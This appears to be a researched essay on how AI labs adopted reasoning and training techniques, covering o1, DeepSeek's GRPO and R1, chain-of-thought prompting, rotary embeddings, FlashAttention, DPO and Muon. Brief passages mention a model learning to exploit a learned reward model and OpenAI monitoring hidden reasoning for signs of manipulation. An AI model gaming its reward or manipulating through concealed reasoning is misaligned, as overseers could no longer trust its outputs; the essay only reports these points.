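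OpenAI's published work was mostly about judging answers. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* describes an early example, in which a language model generated 100 chains of thought for a problem and a second model, the verifier, picked the best one. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times larger without one.

In May 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI extended this to harder, competition-style problems. They paid people to mark individual steps as right or wrong. A verifier trained on these marks picked better answers than one trained only on final answers. But they used the verifier to choose among finished answers, and didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them. A competitor reading OpenAI's papers in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that scoring every step was the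 way forward.

### From Q* to o1

OpenAI was interested in reasoning before these papers came out. Giambattista Parascandolo, who joined in 2021 to work on it, showed some of his first slides in OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, a recorded talk from October 2024. On one slide, a shop sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilograms. Asked for the total weight, GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo told it to think first, it added 203 and 119 to get the correct answer, 322.

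The improvement from step-by-step prompts was unreliable, and the model couldn't keep reasoning for long. Parascandolo said that people rarely write down their inner monologue, so there was little text for a model to imitate. He said many people hoped the model would develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning. Because he chose the slides himself and didn't say when people began hoping for this, the slides show only that OpenAI was testing step-by-step prompts in 2021.

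The public first heard of a result in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Reuters reported that some researchers had written to the board about a discovery, and that some staff thought a project named Q* might be a breakthrough. With vast computing resources, the new model could solve some math problems, but only at the level of schoolchildren. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called "Strawberry", and one of its sources compared the method to STaR. In August R&D World relayed reports that OpenAI might release Strawberry that autumn and was already using it to make training data for another model.

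The link between Strawberry and o1 is well documented, because members of the team discussed the name in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast recorded after the release. The link to Q* rests on anonymous sources. It is plausible, and many outsiders assumed it, but Q* could also have been one of the approaches OpenAI later dropped.

Brown said on a podcast that o1 came out of years of research, much of which hadn't worked. Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and had helped build several specialised systems. Then the team trained a model with the new method, "with a bunch of fixes and changes", and it scored higher than any of those systems. When the model got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and that it should step back. Lightman had doubted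 that a model which only predicts the next token would ever do this.

Brown remembered being convinced at about the same time. The team had long discussed how to make a model notice its mistakes and try another approach. Then they decided to let the model think for longer, at least as a baseline, and it began to do both without anyone having designed it to.

Neither of them dated this moment, but both describe it as happening after Brown joined OpenAI in mid-2023. It therefore fell between mid-2023 and September 2024, and before late November 2023 if Q* was an early form of the same method.

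OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), said that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" had taught the model to use its chain of thought, but did not give the training recipe. One graph showed that accuracy on a mathematics contest rose steadily as OpenAI used more computation for reinforcement learning. Another showed that accuracy also rose as the model used more computation to think before answering.

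OpenAI published several complete chains of thought as examples but showed users only summaries. It gave "competitive advantage" as one reason. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it didn't train the model to make its reasoning follow company policies, and it didn't want to show users reasoning that lacked this training.

### How GRPO works

DeepSeek had published the algorithm that it would use for R1 seven months before o1-preview came out. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from February of that year, introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Each round of training has four steps:

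1. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A reward model or a checking program gives each answer a reward, r.
3. The algorithm works out each answer's advantage, A, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

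The formula for the advantage of answer i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers the potato question four times, and a program gives a reward of 1 for 322 kilograms and 0 for anything else. If exactly one answer is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
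|---|---|---|---|
| 322 kg | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 46 kg | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 203 kg | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 330 kg | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training strongly reinforces the one right answer and mildly discourages each wrong one. If the model later gets three of the four right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one has −1.73. The model therefore learns most from rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant of GRPO that drops such groups.

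Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including tokens in useless or wrong steps. The algorithm doesn't identify which step led to the right answer. Over many groups, though, useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so they gradually become more likely.

Two safeguards prevent the model from changing too quickly. For each answer, the algorithm tries to increase this quantity:

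min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

Here ρ is the probability of the answer under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making the right answer 20% more likely raises the first term from 1.73 to 2.08, and raising its probability further adds nothing. The last term penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model, as in human preference training. D measures the drift and β sets the size of the penalty.

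PPO, the older algorithm from OpenAI, has similar safeguards but estimates the advantage differently. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict from a partly written answer the reward that the finished answer will get. This network is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The prediction is also difficult for long chains of thought, because the model may later discard what it has written so far. GRPO has no value model and instead compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

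OpenAI could probably have managed without GRPO. DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model, and reported the results in the supplement to its 2025 Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but almost as well after careful tuning. A company with many chips and years of experience with PPO could have done the tuning and run the second network that PPO uses, so a leading lab that didn't know about GRPO would have lost little besides some efficiency.

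DeepSeek's first results with GRPO were good but not startling, though it would soon use the same algorithm to train a competitor to OpenAI's best model. It took a 7-billion-parameter model that it had already fine-tuned on worked solutions and trained it further on about 144,000 questions. The model's accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, close to GPT-4's 52.9%. During training, the model wrote 64 answers to each question, none longer than 1,024 tokens, and a learned reward model scored them. DeepSeek also tried scoring every step of an answer, as OpenAI and DeepMind had.

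### R1-Zero and R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models. Only one of them, R1-Zero, was trained purely by reinforcement learning, using GRPO. They started from V3's base model and skipped the usual fine-tuning on examples of good answers, because they suspected that human examples might stop the model from finding better ways to reason. They used a short template to have the model write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

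Guo and colleagues replaced DeepSeekMath's learned reward model with fixed rules for reasoning tasks, because a model can learn to exploit a learned reward model over a long training run. A program compared the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran its code on a set of tests. A correct solution earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earned 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The model also earned a reward for using the tags properly.

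They also let the model reason at far greater length. Its answers could run to 32,768 tokens, 32 times DeepSeekMath's limit. When they doubled this limit after 8,200 training steps, both the model's accuracy and the length of its answers jumped. Training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers in all.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The table compares DeepSeek's results with those OpenAI published in September 2024. The last column scores each model on its most common answer to each question, out of 64 attempts for OpenAI's models and 16 for DeepSeek's.

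| Model | One attempt | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| R1-Zero before reinforcement learning | 15.6% | |
| R1-Zero after reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| R1 | 79.8% | |

The R1-Zero figures come from the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Nature published in September 2025. The first version, from January, gave 71.0% for a single attempt, slightly below o1's score.

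During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. This closely resembles what Lightman had seen at OpenAI, which suggests that the two companies' methods had much in common.

Guo and colleagues write that V3's pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of written reasoning. So the base model could already produce some good solutions, and reinforcement learning made them more frequent.

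R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. This made the model follow instructions better, but its AIME score was 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's. A round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on a broader mixture of reasoning and ordinary writing and ran a final round of reinforcement learning. It used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 steps of that round.

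### The other developers

DeepSeek wasn't the only company to catch up quickly. The table separates published methods from reports and releases that came without a recipe.

| Date | Published method | Internal work, or a release without a recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | OpenAI tests step-by-step prompts on GPT-3 |
| March 2022 | STaR, from Stanford | |
| November 2022 | DeepMind's comparison of rewards for answers and steps | |
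| May 2023 | OpenAI's verifier for individual steps | |
| November 2023 | | Press reports about Q* |
| February 2024 | GRPO, in DeepSeekMath | |
| July 2024 | | Press reports about Strawberry |
| 12 September 2024 | | OpenAI's o1-preview |
| 20 November 2024 | | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview |
| November 2024 | Tulu 3, from Ai2 | |
| 19 December 2024 | | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | |
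| 24 February 2025 | | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

Tulu 3 came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models, data and code. Its researchers ended post-training with reinforcement learning in which a program checked the model's answers. They called this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", now usually shortened to RLVR. The gains were modest, and Tulu 3 wasn't a reasoning model like o1, but Ai2 had published the central mechanism two months before R1 came out.

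Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi k1.5 in the same week as R1. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similarly simple method, with no value model, no scores for individual steps, and no tree search (exploring many possible continuations and following up the best). Because the releases were so close together, neither company is likely to have learned its recipe from the other's paper. But both had seen o1, so the similarity is weaker evidence of independent discovery than it would have been a year earlier.

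Google and Anthropic published no comparable recipes, but judging by their release dates, they can't have learned much from R1's paper. Google released Flash Thinking a month before R1. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with an extended reasoning mode, five weeks after R1, and it would have been hard to build a commercial model from DeepSeek's paper in that time. Amodei wrote in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek that Anthropic was among the companies that had found that this kind of training worked. He had an interest in saying so, but the release soon afterwards makes the claim believable.

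The R1 paper mainly influenced work elsewhere. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all of the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1 "one way or another". The training was also fairly cheap. DeepSeek put its cost at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, not counting earlier experiments.

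### How independent was DeepSeek?

In January 2025 Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on X and wrote that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on its way to o1. Companies rarely give rivals such credit, which makes the statement more believable. But it also served OpenAI by reminding readers that OpenAI had found those ideas first. Chen credited DeepSeek with only "some of" the ideas and didn't name the ones it had missed.

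In the same week, OpenAI said that DeepSeek may have distilled its models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) reported that OpenAI had seen some evidence of distillation by groups based in China. According to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), distillation breaches OpenAI's terms of service. Nolan's *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, also said OpenAI had such evidence. Sacks was describing OpenAI's evidence, so his statement doesn't count as a second source.

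Chen's statement and OpenAI's accusation can both be true. DeepSeek could have worked out the training method on its own and still have trained on text from OpenAI's models.

OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so copying it directly would have been difficult. DeepSeek could have collected o1's final answers, or the shorter reasoning of older models such as GPT-4o. But R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while it learned from its own attempts. Distillation could have given it a better starting point, but doesn't explain most of that rise. R1 is harder to judge, because DeepSeek fine-tuned it on a large set of written examples and hasn't released its training data.

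During the paper's peer review, DeepSeek's researchers responded to the accusation by telling the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3's pre-training data came from the web and included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. In the supplement, they said they hadn't intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI during the cooldown, the last phase of pre-training. That assurance covers only intentional use in that phase, although they also say that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books.

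Sun told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Tunstall, who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure that R1 had seen no OpenAI examples, but thought the replication attempts suggested that the recipe was good enough without them. These attempts are better evidence than DeepSeek's word, but they show only that distillation was unnecessary, and DeepSeek may still have used it.

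In September 2026, three US security agencies widened the accusation to six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Next Web reported that the agencies accused them of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. This makes it more plausible that DeepSeek used distillation at some point. But the agencies had their own interest in the matter, since the US government was competing with China over AI, and an accusation made 20 months after R1's release is weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained that model.

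DeepSeek developed at least the algorithm, GRPO, itself, and published it before o1 existed as a product. The R1 paper credits named employees with proposing GRPO, introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics, and showing that rewards for final answers lead to long chains of thought. The last finding was the crucial one, but the paper doesn't date it. If DeepSeek made it before September 2024, it discovered the core of the method independently, but after that it already knew from OpenAI that reinforcement learning on chains of thought could work very well.

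### What did o1's release give away?

On one view, the little that OpenAI disclosed about o1 was enough to guide competitors. They learned that reinforcement learning on chains of thought brought large gains, and that the gains kept growing with more computation. OpenAI's staff said o1 was a single model, so competitors didn't need to build a complicated system of several models. Brown and Lightman added that backtracking had emerged by itself, so nobody had to write thousands of examples of it. The published chains of thought showed what success would look like, and anyone with a subscription could test the model's strengths and weaknesses.

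The timing supports this view. No other company released a model like o1 in the 22 months between DeepMind's paper and o1-preview, but DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot and Anthropic all did in the five and a half months after o1-preview.

But the clues were easy to misread. Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at Ai2, analysed them in his newsletter Interconnects just after the release. He guessed that o1 generated several candidates for each step of its reasoning, rated them, and continued with the best. He thought OpenAI had probably paid skilled people to write complex reasoning for it to learn from, and that an open copy would need good reward models for individual steps. He expected o1 to be harder to copy than ChatGPT had been. OpenAI has never published its recipe, so he may have been right about parts of o1. But R1-Zero needed none of these things, and Lambert's own team published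 the simpler mechanism in Tulu 3 two months after his analysis. The release hardly amounted to a recipe if an expert could read everything OpenAI had released and still expect a much more complicated method.

Others think that there was little to give away, because the idea was obvious. By early 2023 researchers knew that models did better when they reasoned in steps, and that reinforcement learning could improve a language model. Programs can check answers in mathematics and code. Combining these was not a big step, and STaR and DeepMind's paper had already come close. If so, it is unclear why nobody, including OpenAI, released such a model in 2023.

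Part of the explanation is probably that the method needs a strong base model. If a model never solves a hard problem, all its answers get the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from that problem. In early 2024, DeepSeek gained five percentage points on MATH with a 7-billion-parameter model and short answers. Its far larger gain on AIME came after it had V3, which it didn't release until that December. But Google and OpenAI had strong models much earlier, so this can't be the whole explanation.

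Simple ideas can also take a long time to get working. A researcher whose first attempt fails often can't tell whether the idea is bad or the code has a mistake. Brown compared this to the GPT models, where everyone could see that more data and more chips would help, but getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 still took years. At OpenAI's October talk, someone asked about failed experiments, and one speaker said there had probably been hundreds.

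Researchers may also have neglected the plain version because they expected the answer to be more sophisticated. OpenAI and DeepMind had both published work on scoring individual steps, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had made tree search famous. Brown's account suggests that even OpenAI came to the plain version late, as a baseline. Lightman recalled that Brown repeatedly asked why they didn't let the model think for longer, and that it got better each time they did.

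OpenAI's lead depends on when it had the method working and how much time o1's release saved the other labs. DeepSeek is the best case for an estimate, because it released R1-Lite-Preview only ten weeks after o1-preview and reported similar scores in mathematics. The next table assumes, purely for illustration, that if o1's release helped DeepSeek, it saved six months.

| OpenAI had the method working by | Its lead if the idea was obvious and the release saved no time | Its lead if the release saved six months |
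|---|---|---|
| November 2023, if Q* was the same method | 12 months | 18 months |
| September 2024, when it released o1-preview | 2 months | 8 months |

The bottom row is a minimum, because OpenAI must have had the method working before it could train and test a product. The top row depends on the anonymous reports about Q*. Both figures may overstate the lead slightly, since DeepSeek will have had results before it released a preview. OpenAI was therefore somewhere between two months and a year ahead if the idea was obvious, and between eight months and a year and a half ahead if OpenAI's release helped others get started.

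Ten weeks is very little time to start a project, solve the engineering problems and launch a model. DeepSeek probably had much of the method in September 2024, including GRPO and a team that had used it on mathematics for at least seven months. It may have lacked a reason to use far more computation on the approach and let the model write answers dozens of times longer. The release supplied that reason, and it would have saved the most time for developers that already had most of the method.

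## Which techniques did leading labs take from outside?

Leading labs have adopted techniques from outside, including some from a small Chinese software company and a team at Stanford. They also came to use step-by-step reasoning, which players of a text game were getting from a language model four years before OpenAI released o1-preview. Labs sometimes named the outside source in their own publications, but in other cases they may have found the technique independently.

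### Game players and chain-of-thought prompting

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which a language model writes the story and responds to whatever the player types. In July 2020 it began offering paying players a version that ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI was then letting only approved people use directly. GPT-3 got most multiplication problems wrong if asked for the answer straight away. Players and other early users found that it could solve such problems if they set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the steps. The writer Gwern Branwen, who experimented with GPT-3 a great deal, dates this discovery to July 2020 in *NN Inner Monologue*. Reisner, a staff writer at The Atlantic, credits it to gamers on the message board 4chan in an April 2026 article, "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'".

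In the 2020 post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, one of the early experiments still online, Zachary Robertson got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers inside AI Dungeon. Robertson asked it to explain a two-step method, corrected it when it explained the first step badly, and then used one copy of the model to pick out the next number and another to keep the running total. This worked for small sums but less well for larger ones. Robertson described the idea as unoriginal.

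Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, credited Robertson and a pseudonymous Twitter user with getting GPT-3 to break problems into steps. They explained that this might help because a model that has to answer with its next token must do all its thinking in a single pass through the network, while written steps let it store intermediate results. They suggested replacing the human guide with a general instruction, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." In their own mathematical example, they defined f(x) as x times x and asked for f(f(3)). GPT-3 correctly worked out that f(3) is 9 but then answered 27 instead of 81.

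Google's paper, *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), followed in January 2022. Wei and colleagues gave worked examples to a model with 137 billion parameters, and its accuracy on one set of arithmetic word problems rose from 7.6% to 45.0%. To test other explanations, they had the model write a row of dots before answering, or write the reasoning after the answer, and neither helped. The players had shared impressive examples, but Wei and colleagues measured the effect and showed that the written reasoning was responsible for it.

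"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" found that prompting a model to reason step by step helped only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. This probably explains why gamers discovered the method so early, since most academics in 2020 had no access to a model that large, whereas anyone could use GPT-3 by playing AI Dungeon.

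It is less clear that Google learned the trick from the players. Wei and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell, but for the point that results depend on how a prompt is worded. They could also have started from the older research on training models with written-out solutions. OpenAI probably didn't have the technique before the players did. In its GPT-3 paper, from May 2020, the model got only 29% of two-digit multiplications right, and researchers who knew an easy way to do better would have had good reason to mention it. By 2021 Parascandolo was testing step-by-step prompts at OpenAI. Only an internal experiment dated before July 2020 would show that OpenAI had found the technique first.

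People in AI safety have argued about this case. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the London AI safety company Conjecture, used it as an example of a discovery that took years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon. Others argue that anyone who wanted a language model to do mathematics would try the technique, and that lab staff had often discussed it. The second view is plausible for 2021, when labs were working on mathematics in earnest, but it doesn't show that they had the technique in July 2020.

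### Rotary position embedding

The next technique came from Jianlin Su, who worked at Zhuiyi, a small Chinese company that made conversational software. It changes the attention step of a transformer. Ordinarily, the model gives every token three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To decide how much one token should take from another, it multiplies the first token's query by the second's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The higher the score, the more the first token takes of the second's value. The score doesn't depend on where the two tokens are in the text.

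The designers of the original transformer dealt with this by adding a position signal to each token at the start. Su instead rotated the queries and keys. If we treat two entries of a query as an arrow on a flat surface, the method turns the arrow by an angle θ for each position in the text, and does the same to the matching entries of the key. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, that pair of entries contributes this amount to the score:

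|q| × |k| × cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

Here |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two arrows, and φ is the angle between them before the rotation. The positions appear only as the difference m − n. With an angle of 10° per position, the arrows for tokens at positions 3 and 5 turn by 30° and 50°, and those for tokens at positions 103 and 105 turn by 1,030° and 1,050°. The difference is 20° in both cases, so the model can learn what "two tokens earlier" means once and use it at every position. Other pairs of entries turn more slowly, which helps to distinguish longer distances.

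Su described the method on a Chinese-language blog in March 2021 and published the RoFormer paper with colleagues the next month. *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024) summarises their tests. RoFormer beat the original transformer at translation by only 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. It learned faster than Google's BERT in pre-training, but clearly beat BERT on only three of six datasets. An engineer at a leading lab could reasonably have ignored these results.

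EleutherAI, a volunteer group building open language models, wrote an English explanation of rotary position embedding in April 2021 and used the method in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model released in June. By July, other researchers had tried it on speech in *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021).

Google used rotary position embedding in PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model of April 2022, and credited Su and colleagues in the paper. This is very strong evidence that Google adopted the technique from outside. Google had validated it at scale roughly a year after it appeared, and must have chosen it some months earlier. Meta used it in LLaMA in 2023, and OpenAI used it in the open-weight gpt-oss models of 2025. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a core component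 of modern transformers.

Google probably had no private equivalent that it preferred, because GLaM, its large model from four months before PaLM, used a different way of encoding position. There is less evidence about OpenAI. GPT-3 learned a separate signal for each position, and OpenAI never disclosed which method GPT-4 used. Position encoding is part of a model's design, so a model file from before March 2021 would settle the question if OpenAI released one.

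### FlashAttention

Moving data in and out of memory also slowed the attention step. In a text of N tokens, each token may need a score for every other, so there are about N² scores. With 8,192 tokens that makes 67 million scores, or 134 megabytes at two bytes each, and a model computes many such tables in every layer. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip itself (40 gigabytes and about 20 megabytes on Nvidia's A100). Standard software wrote the whole table of scores to main memory, read it back to turn the scores into weights, wrote the weights out, and read them again, so the chip spent much of its time waiting for data.

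Many researchers had tried to speed up attention by calculating only some of the scores. In *FlashAttention* (2022), Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, argued that such methods often reduced arithmetic without saving much time, because they didn't account for the time spent moving data. Their own method calculated every score, but in blocks small enough to fit in fast memory.

To make a token's weights add up to 1, the chip divides e^s for each score s by the sum of e^s over all the scores. It therefore seems to need every score before it can finish any weight. FlashAttention gets around this by keeping two running totals. The table shows an invented example with four scores in two blocks.

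| Block | Scores | Values | Total of e^s so far | Total of e^s × value so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 2 | 10 and 20 | 10.1 | 175.0 |
| Second | 3 and 0 | 30 and 40 | 31.2 | 817.5 |

Dividing 817.5 by 31.2 gives 26.2, the same answer as working with all four scores at once. The chip can throw away each block of scores after using it. The real program also rescales the totals as it goes, because e^s can become too large for the chip to represent. During training, the chip recalculates the scores when it needs them again, because that is quicker than fetching them from main memory.

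In one test, FlashAttention took 13% more arithmetic than the standard method but moved about a ninth as much data, and it finished in 7 milliseconds instead of 42. A comparison by FLOP alone would have made it look slightly worse. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the usual speedup for attention at two to three times over standard software, with memory use that grows in proportion to the sequence length instead of its square.

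How much FlashAttention sped up a whole training run depended on the software it replaced. Dao and colleagues used it to train a small GPT-2 in 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days using Hugging Face's widely used code and 4.7 days using Nvidia's faster Megatron code. A leading lab with good GPU programmers probably already had code closer in speed to Megatron, or faster.

By the end of 2022, Philippe Tillet, who worked on the GPU programming language Triton at OpenAI, had written a version of FlashAttention. Dao's public code credits his version. So an engineer at OpenAI had tried the method within about seven months of its publication. In August 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it had trained the gpt-oss models with FlashAttention.

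Parts of the idea already existed inside large companies. Nvidia researchers had published the trick with running totals in 2018. In December 2021, five months before FlashAttention, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google published a way to calculate attention without storing all the scores. Their method saved memory but ran at about the same speed as ordinary attention, whereas the Stanford team's method was also faster.

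Another lab could have written an equivalent of FlashAttention and kept it private. This would be very hard to detect, because FlashAttention gives the same results as ordinary attention, apart from rounding, so the finished model contains no evidence of which was used. A developer can even switch to FlashAttention in the middle of a training run. OpenAI could have done so with GPT-4, whose pre-training ended three months after the paper came out. Only dated code or an account from someone who was there could show what OpenAI did.

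### Direct preference optimisation

Another Stanford team simplified RLHF, in which the developer maximises the reward model's score, r, minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the original model, π₀. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that this problem has an exact solution. For any reward model, the best possible language model is:

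π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

It raises the probability of answers with high rewards, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x), because there are far too many possible answers. But the formula can be turned around to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula for people's choices uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. If people preferred answer A to answer B, the loss is:

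−log σ(β log[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The formula no longer contains a reward model, so the developer can train the language model directly on the comparisons. At the start, π equals π₀, so the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, then with β = 0.1 the predicted chance rises to 53% and the loss falls to 0.63.

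Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation (DPO) on models with at most 6 billion parameters. They used human preference data that OpenAI had published with its summarisation work and Anthropic with its assistant, and could hardly have run the experiments without it. With GPT-4 as the judge, their model's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained with PPO.

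Small developers adopted DPO first. Hugging Face used it for a chatbot called Zephyr in October 2023, and Mistral used it for the chat version of Mixtral that December. In April 2024, eleven months after the paper, Meta announced that it had used DPO along with PPO in Llama 3. In July, Meta reported using DPO on a 405-billion-parameter version, nearly 70 times larger than the largest model Rafailov and colleagues had tried. It wrote that DPO had needed less computation than methods like PPO for large models and had performed better, especially at following instructions.

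OpenAI added DPO to its fine-tuning service in December 2024 so customers could tune GPT-4o on their own preference comparisons. OpenAI evidently thought the method was good enough to sell, but this doesn't show that it trains its own models with DPO, and it may well have preferred not to. In a 2024 comparison led by researchers at Tsinghua University, Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that carefully tuned PPO did better than DPO. DPO's main attraction is its simplicity, which matters less to a company with years of experience in reinforcement learning.

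A leading lab could have derived DPO before Stanford did, since the formula for the best model was already published and the rest takes a few lines of algebra. But a lab with working reward models had little reason to look for a way to do without them. Nobody at a leading lab seems to have claimed an earlier version, though a page of dated notes would be enough to prove one.

### Muon

Keller Jordan's Muon is an optimiser that works out the adjustments for a whole matrix, or table, of parameters together. For years most developers of language models used AdamW, which sets the size of each parameter's adjustment separately.

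At each step, training produces a matrix of proposed changes, M, averaged over recent steps. This matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold independent directions of change and Σ holds their strengths, called singular values. A few directions are usually much stronger than the rest, so an optimiser that followed M directly would mostly change the model in those. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps every direction but makes their strengths about equal. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), this is meant to help the model learn in the rare directions too.

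Calculating U and V exactly would be slow. Muon first scales M down so that no strength is above 1, and then applies a formula to the matrix five times. The effect of the formula on each strength s is:

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Suppose M has two directions, one 20 times as strong as the other. After scaling, their strengths are about 1.00 and 0.05. After five rounds, they are about 0.70 and 0.76, which is close enough to equal for training. The formula needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly.

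Jordan developed the Muon optimiser in a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. In October 2024, Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. That December, Jordan described it in a blog post written with several collaborators, and reported that a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached its target in 10 hours with Muon, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW. Jordan never wrote a formal paper. In the post, Jordan complained that the research literature was full of optimisers that nobody used despite claims that they beat AdamW, and that researchers often made these claims without tuning AdamW properly. A speed competition makes this less likely to go uncorrected, because anyone who can tune the old method better can retake the record.

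Moonshot tested Muon on a larger scale in February 2025 and reported that it needed about half as much computation as AdamW. The reference list of *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) lists Jianlin Su, who had invented rotary embedding at Zhuiyi four years earlier, as a co-author of Moonshot's report. In July, nine months after Muon was used in a 25-minute training run, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a modified Muon that stopped attention scores from growing too large. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) also lists GLM-4.5, from another Chinese developer, among the models that used Muon.

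Kimi K2 shows that Muon works at that size but not how much it helps, because Moonshot didn't also train K2 with AdamW for comparison. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) says an optimiser's advantage in small models may not last in large ones. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford found some evidence of this in 2025. Compared with carefully tuned AdamW, optimisers like Muon sped up training by about 1.4 times for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion.

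It is also uncertain whether any leading lab uses Muon. OpenAI hired Jordan around the end of 2024, so it has certainly known about Muon since then. Yuchen Jin, one of Jordan's collaborators, wrote in 2025 that the blog post had got Jordan the job and guessed that Jordan was using Muon to train GPT-5, but a friendly collaborator's guess is weak evidence. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) describes Muon and similar optimisers as beginning to replace AdamW, but leading labs rarely say which optimiser they use, and it is hard to tell from a finished model.

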